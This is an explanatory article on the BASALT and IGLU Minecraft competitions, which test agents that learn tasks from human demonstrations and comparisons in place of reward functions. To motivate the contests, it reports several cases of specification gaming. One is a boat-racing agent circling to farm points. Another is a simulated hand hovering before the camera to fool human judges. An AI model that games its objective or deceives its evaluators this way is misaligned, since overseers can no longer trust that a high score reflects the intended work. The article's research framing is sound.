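# BASALT and IGLU: Minecraft competitions on learning what people want

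## Why hold a contest with no reward function

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) and IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment) were research competitions in which teams built artificial agents for the video game Minecraft or a simplified copy of it. Both ran in 2021 and 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. BASALT agents had to carry out loosely worded tasks, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, and people watched videos of the agents and judged which had done better. IGLU entrants worked on agents that build structures out of coloured blocks from a person's typed instructions and ask a question when an instruction is unclear. In both contests, the agent had to do what a person wanted without a formula that defined it.

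### How a score can defeat its purpose

Many agents that play games learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program called the reward function scores what it did, and training adjusts the agent so that its later actions score higher. For chess, the reward function can be very short, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

An agent can score highly on a reward function without doing what its designers wanted. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes a case that has become a standard example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for finishing it. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Its agent instead found an isolated lagoon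 where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to set a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A better reward function would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Better learning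 algorithms do not help, because they are more likely to find the loophole. A weak learner may miss it and so end up closer to what the designer meant.

In their proposal for the first contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) trace the problem with reward functions to the way training treats them as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation, including those the designer never pictured. They would rather treat a reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, which may be flawed or incomplete. For some tasks, hardly any such evidence is available. A short program could check a Minecraft world for flowing water, but nobody has a hand-written test for whether a picture of the water is scenic.

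### What people can supply instead

Learning from human feedback means training an agent on signals from people, such as demonstrations or comparisons, instead of a hand-written reward function. Shah and colleagues use "feedback" for any information about the designer's intent, even if it doesn't correct something the agent did. Their example from outside games is summarising articles. The details that matter in a summary vary from article to article, but researchers had already trained strong summarisers by having a model imitate human summaries and then learn from people's choices between pairs of summaries.

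A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, with the screen image, key presses and mouse movements captured 20 times per second. For the waterfall task, it might show a player climbing a hill, pouring out a bucket of water and stepping back to take the picture.

The most direct way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to predict the action a human demonstrator took in the same situation. The agent then plays by taking the actions it predicts. The method doesn't mark which actions matter, so a clone can predict nearly all of them correctly and still miss the one the task depends on. Shah and colleagues gave entrants a cloned agent as a starting point. On the waterfall task, it learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but typically did not make one. They attribute this to the fact that pouring water makes up a tiny fraction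 of the recorded actions.

A pairwise comparison is a person's verdict on which of two videos shows the task done better, or that they are equal. If one clip shows an agent wandering across a plain and the other shows an agent pouring water down a cliff, the judge picks the cliff, and never has to decide how many points either clip deserves. With enough verdicts, researchers can train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and then train an agent to score well on that. The arithmetic that ties verdicts to scores is simple. Shah and colleagues offered entrants a version of it, so that they could simulate a judge while testing their code. It simplifies to this:

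$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \, (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here A and B are two clips of play, P is the chance that the judge prefers A, R is the reward each clip earns, and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better clip. With β at 1, a clip worth one point more wins about 73 percent of the time, and a clip worth three points more wins about 95 percent. At β = 0 the judge chooses at random. Training a reward model means searching for the values of R that would make the judge's verdicts likely.

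Learning from human feedback does not close the loophole for good. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand trained on human judgements of whether it was grasping an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the person watching. The hand exploited a flaw in the person's judgement instead of one in a programmed reward. Further feedback can correct such a trick if somebody notices it.

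The last basic term is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows at the start. A kitchen helper, for example, may want the cook's dinner to turn out well without having heard the menu. The helper can learn more by watching what the cook reaches for, such as lentils, or by asking. The BASALT proposal gives a similar case, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent and ask her to confirm, or even refuse. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hold off like this, so Shah and colleagues suggest training it to check with the user whenever a person in its place would.

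The organizers also hoped these methods could help regulate software. A legislature cannot easily define "fair" or "safe" for a piece of software, but it might require developers to train the software to match what a reasonable person would call fair. They acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree and that the method can only match the predictions of some particular person.

### Minecraft, MineRL and the diamond

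Minecraft is a three-dimensional, first-person game in which players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and use them to craft tools and put up buildings. It sets no single objective, so players choose their own, such as digging mines or spending a month on a cathedral.

For BASALT this lack of an objective was the main attraction, because many standard test environments hint at the goal far more than Minecraft does. In many Atari games, an agent that does not take the winning actions gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, still reach high scores. Shah and colleagues mention a similar result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, since agents that survive longer in Hopper also tend to score higher. A good result in these environments is therefore weak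 evidence that the agent has learned anything about what its designer wanted.

The IGLU organisers had more practical reasons for choosing Minecraft. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU*, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2021) write that its coarse grid of blocks and simple physics keep the language problem manageable. They add that tools for logging what players do already exist, and that the game's popularity should make it easier to find people willing to play alongside an agent.

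BASALT also built on an earlier contest. MineRL is a software and data project that lets learning agents play Minecraft, and in 2019 its team began running a contest now known as MineRL Diamond. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) described its aim in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*. The best-known results in reinforcement learning required ever more practice, which put them out of reach of most laboratories, so the organisers wanted methods that could use human demonstrations to reduce the practice needed. They released a dataset of over 60 million moments of human play.

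The task was to obtain a diamond, which in Minecraft requires a long chain of tools and materials. The reward function was easy to write because the game tracks what the player is carrying. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the scheme: 1 point for the first item in the chain, double the previous reward for each further step, and four times the previous reward for the diamond. The finalists' agents had to learn from scratch within 8 million frames, or roughly 110 hours of play. More than 1,000 people registered and teams made 662 submissions. No agent obtained a diamond, though the best one reached the penultimate item in the chain. The organisers kept the task for the following year, as *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021)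 explains.

In the Diamond contest, human play helped agents more quickly reach a score that everybody could already compute. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that they wanted demonstrations and other feedback to *replace* the reward function in their own contest.

### The two contests, 2021 to 2023

Rohin Shah started BASALT because he was frustrated by the lack of good benchmarks for learning from preferences. He led it from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues there who included Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Brandon Houghton, William Guss, Stephanie Milani and Nicholay Topin, of OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University, joined from the MineRL side, along with Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd, the company whose platform hosted the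 contest. They wanted to find out whether anyone could train an agent to do a task defined only by a paragraph of English.

Julia Kiseleva of Microsoft Research led IGLU, with partners at the University of Amsterdam, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the Russian institute AIRI, Amazon's Alexa AI and Facebook AI. Two of the organisers, Alexey Skrynnik and Aleksandr Panov, had led the team that won the 2019 Diamond contest. The organisers asked how to build an agent that learns a task from instructions in ordinary language while working with the person who gives them. They took the contest's two roles from an earlier collection of Minecraft dialogues. The Architect knows what structure to build and gives instructions, and the Builder places the blocks.

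The series unfolded as follows.

- 2021: Both contests ran for the first time. BASALT opened in July, with four tasks and a set of demonstrations for each. In IGLU, as Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, report, teams could enter an Architect or a "silent" Builder that follows instructions and cannot ask about them. The organisers thought a Builder that asks questions too difficult for the first year and put it off.
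- 2022: BASALT returned with the same four tasks and a new starting point. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe how entrants could now begin from VPT, or Video PreTraining, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. For IGLU's second edition, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), in *IGLU 2022*, made clarifying questions a task of their own. They also dropped the real game, which ran too slowly for large-scale training, in favour of a stripped-down copy that ran up to 85 times faster.
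- 2023: Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, with nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and over 3,000 human comparisons of agents and players. They noted that after two contests no agent had matched human performance.

The two contests differ most in how anyone could tell that an agent had succeeded. BASALT had no programmed score for any of its four tasks. Entrants got a description and a Minecraft world that sent back images and never a number, and at the end people compared the videos. The rules even stopped entrants from making a score of their own out of the game's internal data: a team could not, for instance, extract a signal that the agent was standing in a village and train on it. (In 2022 the organisers did add a practice track with an ordinary reward function, for a diamond shovel, so that newcomers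 could learn the software.)

IGLU had a score from the start. A program compared the blocks the Builder had placed with the target structure the Architect had in mind, and entrants could train against the result. But the Builder couldn't see the target and had to work it out from the conversation and the half-built blocks.

In IGLU the organisers had the right answer and the agent had to infer it, while in BASALT nobody had one in a form that a program could check. If an IGLU Builder puts a red block in the wrong corner, anyone can count the misplaced blocks, but how good a BASALT photograph of a waterfall is depends on the judgement of the people looking at it. IGLU's score still had the boat's problem of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Kiseleva and colleagues had to change it for 2022 because the 2021 version credited a Builder for the best point it reached rather than for its final structure,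 which favoured agents that acted at random.

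## The four BASALT tasks and the feedback entrants could use

Entrants and judges read the same English paragraph describing each BASALT task, and it was the closest thing the contest had to a definition of success. The organisers rewrote the four paragraphs for 2022, mostly to add detail. Milani and colleagues reprint the 2022 versions in their retrospective.

### What the agents had to do

The organisers expected FindCave to be the easiest task. The agent starts on a grassy plain and has three minutes to look for a cave. Once inside one, it presses the Escape key to end the attempt. It may not dig down from the surface, since that would get it underground without finding a cave.

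In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water, some cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel. Within five minutes it should "build a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot from which it can "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever is on the screen when the agent presses Escape. In 2021 the agent took the picture by throwing a snowball, and it carried two buckets of water, which are enough to make an endless supply in Minecraft.

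In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent starts in or near a village and is given fences, gates, carrots, wheat and wheat seeds. It has five minutes to build a pen beside one of the houses and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. The food is for luring animals; chickens, for example, follow a player holding seeds. The agent may kill an animal of the wrong kind that wanders into the pen, but it must not harm the village. The organisers give examples of harm, such as taking animals from the villagers' own pens or attacking villagers, and leave other cases to common sense.

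BuildVillageHouse, which the organisers meant to be the hardest task, also starts in or near a village. The agent gets building materials for several kinds of landscape and has twelve minutes to build a house in the local style, in an appropriate place. It then turns around slowly to show the walls and roof. The organisers write that they prefer "slight deviations" from the existing houses to an exact copy, so a program that scored the new house by comparing it block by block with its neighbours would wrongly favour exact copies.

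Agents could see and do different things in the two contests. In 2021, an agent received a 64 by 64 pixel image and, on every task except FindCave, extra information such as the contents of its inventory. It could craft an item with a single command. For 2022, according to the change list for MineRL's new software, the image grew to 640 by 360 pixels and the inventory data and crafting commands were removed. To craft something, an agent now had to open the inventory screen and move items with the mouse, as AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* explains. It acted 20 times a second, so a full five-minute attempt at the waterfall task took 6,000 decisions. A single accidental press of Escape ended the attempt, and the image on screen at that moment counted as the agent's picture.

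### A reward function for the waterfall

Suppose a designer tries to write a reward function for MakeWaterfall anyway. An obvious start is to give a point each time the agent pours out its bucket:

$$R_1 = \text{number of times the agent pours water}$$

If the designer rewards every pour, the agent can stand still, pouring water and scooping it back up until the five minutes run out, much as OpenAI's boat circled its lagoon. If the designer rewards only the first pour, the agent earns the reward by tipping the water out at its feet, which makes only a puddle.

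The designer then decides to pay for height, where *h* is the number of blocks the water falls:

$$R_2 = h$$

Now a 20-block drop down a cliff earns 20 points and the puddle earns almost nothing. But the agent can also pour the water anywhere and dig straight down beneath it with a pickaxe. The water flows down the shaft, and each block the agent removes adds a point. A 30-block fall inside a shaft, where nobody can see it, earns more than the cliff.

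So far the formula ignores the photograph. Let θ be the angle between the direction the agent is facing and the direction of the waterfall when it presses Escape. The square brackets below equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 if it does not:

$$R_3 = h \times [\theta \le 20^\circ]$$

The agent can meet this condition with its face against the water, which gives a picture of plain blue. It can also face the waterfall from behind a hill. The designer adds two more conditions, a clear view and a distance *d* of between 10 and 40 blocks:

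$$R_4 = h \times [\theta \le 20^\circ] \times [10 \le d \le 40] \times [\text{clear view}]$$

This rules out the shaft, the close-up and the hill, but an agent could still pile its cobblestone into a column one block wide, empty the bucket over the top, back away and press Escape. The picture would show water running down a grey post. The designer could penalize cobblestone, but people also build good waterfalls with it. Points for trees or sunlight in the frame would be further guesses about what makes a view scenic.

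An agent that maximised $R_4$ would at least make a waterfall, which the organisers' own cloned agent typically failed to do. But nothing in the formula represents "beautiful" or "scenic". The designer also found each loophole by watching the agent and disliking what it did, so a person's judgement was already guiding the training, though slowly and through code.

The judges' verdicts in 2022 show the same gap between making a waterfall and making a good one. BEDD reports that the winning team's agent made waterfalls at a rate close to that of human players but did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. The paper also looks for rough signs of progress that a team could track during training. People clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks and pours water, roughly 20 to 40 times in a waterfall recording, so an agent that never clicks it is probably failing. Milani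 and colleagues warn against training on such counts directly, because an agent could exploit them by simply clicking 30 times.

BASALT entrants could not have used $R_4$ as it stands, because it relies on height, distance and line of sight, which come from the game's internal data. The organisers had banned the use of that data because developers working outside games have no simulator to read it from. An entrant would have had to estimate these quantities from the image, perhaps with a network trained on pictures that people had labelled.

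### What BASALT gave up by not hiding a reward

Researchers already had an easy way to test learning from human feedback. They would take a benchmark with a known reward function, hide the reward from the agent, train the agent on demonstrations or comparisons, and then calculate the reward it would have earned. In the competition proposal, Shah and colleagues object that these benchmarks, which designers built to be hard for reinforcement learning, can still contain hints about the goal, as the Atari games do.

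The Hopper robot that learned from a constant reward shows how such hints can mislead. In a 2018 experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used GAIL, a method in which a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent is rewarded when that network mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. They fixed the second network's output at a constant, so the agent received log 2, or about 0.69, at every step. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps therefore collects 693 points and one that falls after 100 steps collects 69, whether or not either moves like the demonstrator. Someone who saw only the final score could easily have thought the robot had learned from the demonstrations.

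A hidden reward can also leak through the researcher. If she trains twenty versions of her agent and keeps the one with the best hidden score, she has used the reward function to choose the agent, even though the agent never received the reward. She couldn't do this for a task like the scenic picture, which has no such score.

Minecraft removes most of the first problem. An agent can survive for five minutes in the hills without going near water, so it learns nothing about the task from staying alive. This is less true of FindCave, where an agent that merely likes to explore would probably walk into some caves, though it would still have to press Escape inside one. The starting items are also a hint that VPT may be able to use, because it had learned from videos of people who use fences and wheat to keep animals. An agent that starts from raw pixels doesn't have that knowledge.

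BASALT deals with the leak by having no score to tune against, which made evaluation expensive. The organisers expected human comparisons to cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay for them only once, at the end. In their retrospective on the first contest, Shah and colleagues list the difficulty of judging whether a change had improved an agent among the likely reasons for the low turnout. They also point out that an agent's score depends on which other agents it faced, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

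The organisers had predicted some of this trouble in their proposal. Two people may disagree about the same pair of videos, and a low score doesn't show a team what went wrong. The organisers planned to ask judges extra questions about each video, but expected this to help only partly. They also accepted that judges might overlook something the organisers cared about, or give too much weight to something trivial. They did not think this mattered much for the contest, because entrants should aim to please the judges. In a real application, though, they thought somebody would have to check that the judges' opinions matched what was valuable. BASALT can therefore show that an agent did what readers of a task description liked, which may differ from what the description's author had in mind.

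In return, the organisers could keep the rules loose. Any method that satisfied a judge counted as progress, and Shah and colleagues report hardly any questions about the rules, unlike the organisers of other competitions. Entrants could still use a known reward when trying out the simulated judge, on a tree-chopping task. The trade-off seems good for finding out whether a method can learn a goal from people at all, but it is poor for measuring small improvements, because noise in the verdicts can hide them.

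### What entrants could train on

Shah and colleagues called their approach "no-holds-barred". Apart from the ban on using the game's internal data, entrants could use almost any method, including rules written by hand. They could ignore the organisers' demonstrations, record their own, or have people give feedback while the agent was training.

For teams unsure where to start, AIcrowd suggested several kinds of feedback on the 2021 contest page. Comparisons work best once an agent has learned something from demonstrations, since a judge learns little from two videos of agents spinning at random. Corrections suit specific faults. For example, a person might watch the cloned agent walk past a good cliff and mark when it should have poured the water. AIcrowd also recommended giving the agent a memory. The organisers' cloned agent had none, so it could hardly tell a waterfall it had made from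 a natural one.

A team that wanted live feedback had to write software to collect it from a remote contractor, who would be fluent in English and have read at most ten pages of instructions. The software could ask for help in batches, such as ten minutes every hour or so, and had to cope with waits of several hours. AIcrowd warned that contractors might struggle to play Minecraft well over a remote connection, which made comparisons and corrections more practical than live demonstrations.

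Entrants could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback across all four tasks. An early draft had proposed $100 of computing and five hours of feedback per task, or twice as much human time in total. Judges in the 2022 contest took about five minutes to compare each pair of videos, including writing reasons and answering several other questions. At that pace, ten hours would give a team fewer than 120 comparisons, or about 30 per task, though short clips with a single question would go faster.

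The limits mattered because the organisers retrained the finalists' agents after the judging. They inspected the leading teams' code and ran it again on a standard machine with one graphics processor, to catch any team that had trained its agent by forbidden means and then submitted code that followed the rules. The retrained agent only had to behave much like the original, whose score still decided the ranking. In 2021 all the retrained agents passed. The organisers were prepared to hire contractors to give live feedback during retraining, but none of the top teams had used any.

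In both years the organisers removed any file over 30 megabytes from a team's code before retraining, to stop teams from bringing in large datasets or pre-trained models. The 2022 rules, in AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition*, exempted VPT and the official demonstrations, which were already on the training machine. A team's own data could not exceed 30 megabytes in total. Teams could also upload other models within that limit, provided that the models were public by 1 July 2022 and had not been trained on Minecraft. The official recordings take up about 1.8 gigabytes per hour, so 30 megabytes would hold roughly one minute of play in the same format, though it could hold many labels or small images.

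### The demonstrations

In 2021 entrants received between 40 and 80 demonstrations per task. For 2022 OpenAI paid for a much larger collection. Twenty contractors with experience of recording Minecraft play did the tasks for $20 an hour between April and July of that year, and three of the organisers added recordings of their own. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues give these figures for each task:

| Task | Attempts | Hours | Average length | Time limit | Ended by the player |
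|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 5 minutes | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 5 minutes | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 12 minutes | 92% |
| All four | 13,128 | 361 | 99 seconds | | 95% |

The hours are nearly equal across the tasks, but the number of attempts is not. An agent learning to build a house had 778 complete examples, about a seventh as many as one learning to find a cave. (The recording software cut long attempts into five-minute files, which is why the collection contains nearly 14,000 videos.)

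The total of 361 hours conflicts with the 2022 retrospective, in which Milani and colleagues write that the organisers released "over 600h" of demonstrations. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because BEDD contains 26 million image-action pairs, which come to 361 hours at 20 pairs per second. The $10,000 the organisers set aside for contractors would also have bought only 500 hours of work at $20 an hour. Somebody may have mistaken gigabytes for hours, since the collection takes up 651 gigabytes, but the organisers do not explain the larger number in either paper.

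BEDD counts an attempt as a success if the player chose to end it, instead of dying or running out of time. This is a weak test. It counts a FindCave player who pressed Escape within two seconds, probably by accident, and leaves out 67 attempts in which the player found a cave and kept exploring. Several players finished their waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out, so these attempts did not count either. BEDD estimates, without a check of every video, that such cases make up under 1 percent of the collection and are too few to affect training. Even without these errors, the success label would not show whether a waterfall was beautiful.

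The recordings also contain few examples of players choosing when to take the picture, which is the decision that matters most for the result. An average waterfall attempt lasts about 1,680 frames, and the player takes the photograph in one of them.

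## BASALT agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons

The organisers' baseline agents learned from these recordings frame by frame, so taking the photograph was given no more weight than any one step up the hill. Several teams used the same recordings more effectively. A few also tried to learn from comparisons, with much less success.

### What a cloned agent learns

In both years the baseline was a behavioural clone, and its training minimises this loss:

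$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the player pressed or moved at frame *t*, $o_1$ to $o_t$ are the images up to that frame, and π is the probability the agent gives to the player's action. An agent that gave each of the player's actions a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The 2021 baseline had no memory, so it used only the current image.

A clone learns little about when to take the photograph because that one action adds little to the summed loss. Suppose an agent assigns 90 percent probability to each of the other 1,679 actions in an average waterfall attempt. Those frames add 177 to the loss. If the agent has learned only that Escape, the key that takes the photograph, turns up about once in 1,680 frames, the photograph adds 7.4. Perfect timing would remove the 7.4, but raising the ordinary predictions from 90 to 91 percent would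 remove about 19. Training therefore mostly improves the predictions of walking and looking around. If the agent then plays by sampling actions from its predicted probabilities, it has about a 30 percent chance of pressing Escape within the first 30 seconds.

Cloning also suffers from drift. The agent learns from situations that skilled players got into, but when it plays, its own actions determine what it meets next. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes how small errors compound when an agent leaves the situations in the recordings. For example, an agent that turns slightly too far on a ridge may slide into a ravine. If no recorded player fell into one, its predictions there are guesses, which lead to further mistakes. If the agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a slip at each frame, it would get through an average waterfall attempt without one only 19 percent of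 the time.

It is also hard to know when to stop training a clone. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes a cloned agent that placed fifth in the 2019 Diamond contest. Its performance varied a great deal depending on when training stopped. The team could see this in the Diamond score, but a BASALT entrant would have had to watch videos from each stage of training.

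### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

Team obsidian, which came second in 2021, trained its agent through practice in Minecraft as well as on the recordings. It used IQ-Learn, whose first author, Divyansh Garg, was on the team. Older methods such as GAIL train one network to act and a second to evaluate the result. Garg and colleagues describe these methods as unstable and sensitive to small details of the code.

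IQ-Learn replaces the two networks with a single function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which scores taking action *a* in situation *s* and counts what is likely to follow. The policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the reward both come from it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} \qquad r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

*V* is the value of a situation, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

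Take an agent on a cliff edge with two choices. Pouring the water has a *Q* of 2 and walking on has a *Q* of 0. The first formula makes the agent pour 88 percent of the time. If pouring leads to a situation worth 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for pouring is 2 − 1.485, or about 0.52. If walking on leads to a situation worth 1, its reward is −0.99. Nobody wrote these rewards. They follow from *Q*, which training fits to the demonstrations by maximising

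$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward for the steps the players took, so training raises it. The function φ keeps that reward from growing without limit. In one version, φ(x) is $x - x^2/4\alpha$, where α is a positive constant, which stops rising when the reward reaches 2α. The second term subtracts the value of the starting situation $s_0$, which prevents training from simply raising every score.

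The second term also lets the agent learn from its own attempts. With each step properly discounted, the differences V(*s*) − γV(*s′*) along any attempt add up to the starting value, so training can estimate the term from any play, including the agent's own. In the online version, which obsidian used, half of the steps come from demonstrations and half from the agent's attempts. Overall, training raises the reward for steps that players took and lowers it for steps that only the agent takes. An agent that keeps sliding into the ravine therefore learns that players don't do this, whereas a clone gets no information about its own mistakes.

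IQ-Learn did well on standard tests. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it matched the expert after a single demonstration, scoring 3,546 against the expert's 3,533. On Humanoid, a harder simulated robot, it scored 5,227 against the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233.

In BASALT, team obsidian used the same approach for all four tasks, changing only details such as the model's size and the available actions. The team added no labels or other human input beyond the demonstrations. It also gave the agent an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame. According to Shah and colleagues, this let the agent learn more complex behaviour than similar agents without a memory. One example is swimming, which requires repeating one action over many frames.

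The memory helped most on the waterfall task. After the agent pours its water and turns round, it may see a bare hillside that looks just like the one it crossed on the way up. An agent without a memory must act the same way in both places, so it walks off. Obsidian's agent learned to stay nearby and end the attempt, and the team found that this often decided whether it succeeded. Training on longer stretches of play also helped. The agent still tended to stop too early, so the team let it end an attempt only when its confidence in that action passed a threshold.

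The organisers used TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and an uncertainty from match results, to turn the judges' verdicts into ratings. They then rescaled the ratings so that an average entry scored about zero. Obsidian had the highest score of any team on FindCave, 1.07, and scored 0.21 on the waterfall task, where the baseline scored −0.43.

IQ-Learn recovers a reward that measures how closely a step resembles what players did. It treats every demonstration as equally good, so it can learn from the recordings that players pour water off cliffs, but not which player's waterfall was nicer.

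### VPT and the 2022 baseline

The 2021 agents had to learn to see and walk, as well as do the task, from at most 80 recordings. In 2022, agents could start from VPT, a model which could already move around in Minecraft.

Minecraft videos are plentiful online, but they don't record which keys the player pressed, so they can't be used directly for behavioral cloning. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that guesses each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than cloning. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, but predicting that movement from earlier frames alone requires knowing what the player wants. The model got 90.6 percent of key presses right on recordings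 it had not trained on.

OpenAI then collected about 270,000 hours of online video and kept roughly 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without logos or other clutter. The model filled in the missing actions, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict them using the cloning loss described above. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. That is roughly 1,600 times the processor time BASALT allowed for retraining a team's agents, although the contest used a different processor.

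Without further training, the VPT agent chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and found villages. It could also make crafting tables, but made only 0.19 an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Baker and colleagues had a similar problem to Kanervisto and his co-authors. After 7 of 30 passes through the data, the model's predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse, but the agent's behaviour in the game did not, and later versions of the model were better starting points for further training. A team using prediction error to decide when to stop could easily have stopped too soon.

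*Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (2025) extends VPT's idea with a method called BCV-LR, which learns its own code for the change between one video frame and the next. The agent learns to predict these codes, and a decoder turns them into real actions.

The organisers' 2022 baseline was a VPT model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the BASALT demonstrations, again with the cloning loss. It averaged −0.32 over the four tasks, well above the −1.35 of an agent that acted at random. Milani and colleagues write that every agent in that year's contest could find its way around the world, and that the entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

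Fine-tuned agents also kept some of VPT's habits. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned VPT models on 100 recordings of players looking for caves. The agents often began by chopping trees, which is a sensible way to start an ordinary game of Minecraft but doesn't help find a cave. The researchers attribute this to the small number of recordings and expect that training on the full set would have helped but taken much longer.

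### Copying the most similar recording

UniTeam, which came second in 2022, used VPT without fine-tuning it. Its agent looks for a moment in the recordings that resembles its current situation and copies what the player did next. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

Before the agent plays, VPT converts moments from the recordings into lists of 1,024 numbers, each summarising the current image and up to 128 earlier ones. During play, VPT does the same for the agent's situation, and the program finds the closest recorded list. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries.

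The agent then repeats the recorded player's keys and mouse movements while the program keeps measuring the distance. It searches again if the distance exceeds 0.35 or after 128 steps, about six seconds. If the agent bumps into a tree that the recorded player didn't face, the two lists quickly diverge and a new search begins. On FindCave, such a search reduced the average distance from 0.37 to 0.17. The agent also stands still for the first second of every attempt, because a summary of a single image contains little information about the situation.

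Search has an advantage with rare actions. A clone has to learn to press Escape from thousands of frames in which nobody pressed it, while an agent that follows a recording to its end can copy the one press it contains. The 2023 experiment did not test this, because Malato and colleagues disabled Escape for all agents. They ran the agents in 20 worlds chosen for having caves and counted an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. UniTeam's method succeeded 40 percent of the time. The three fine-tuned VPT models, from smallest to largest, succeeded 15, 25 and 30 percent of the time, and GAIL never found a cave. These figures measure the ability to find a cave more than the ability to recognize when the task is done. In one successful attempt, the agent entered a cave after about 15 seconds, wandered inside and was killed at 30 seconds.

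The agent also sometimes faced a cave, turned away and came back a few seconds later. Malato and colleagues suspect that the recorded players had turned away because of enemies. If so, the agent was copying a reaction to enemies that may not have been in its own cave.

UniTeam had the best FindCave score in the contest, 0.56, but scored −0.10 on the waterfall task. Copying a recorded walk across a meadow works even when the agent's meadow differs a little from the recorded one. Pouring water over an edge probably requires more precision, because a movement that took the recorded player to the edge may leave the agent two blocks short. Malato and colleagues also found that VPT's lists depend heavily on how a scene looks, so the closest match may show a player in similar hills at an earlier stage of the task.

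The agent can switch tasks as soon as someone gives it different recordings. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a later account of the method, presents it as a way to avoid training that takes a lot of compute.

### Giving rare actions more weight

Team voggite, which came third in 2022, changed the cloning loss itself. It ran all the demonstrations through VPT once and stored the results, then trained a small network on them, which made experiments fast. It also gave each action a weight that depended on how often the action occurred:

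$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(a_t) \log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

With a weight *w* of 100 for pouring and 1 for everything else, a mistake on the pouring frame counts as much as 100 mistakes on ordinary frames.

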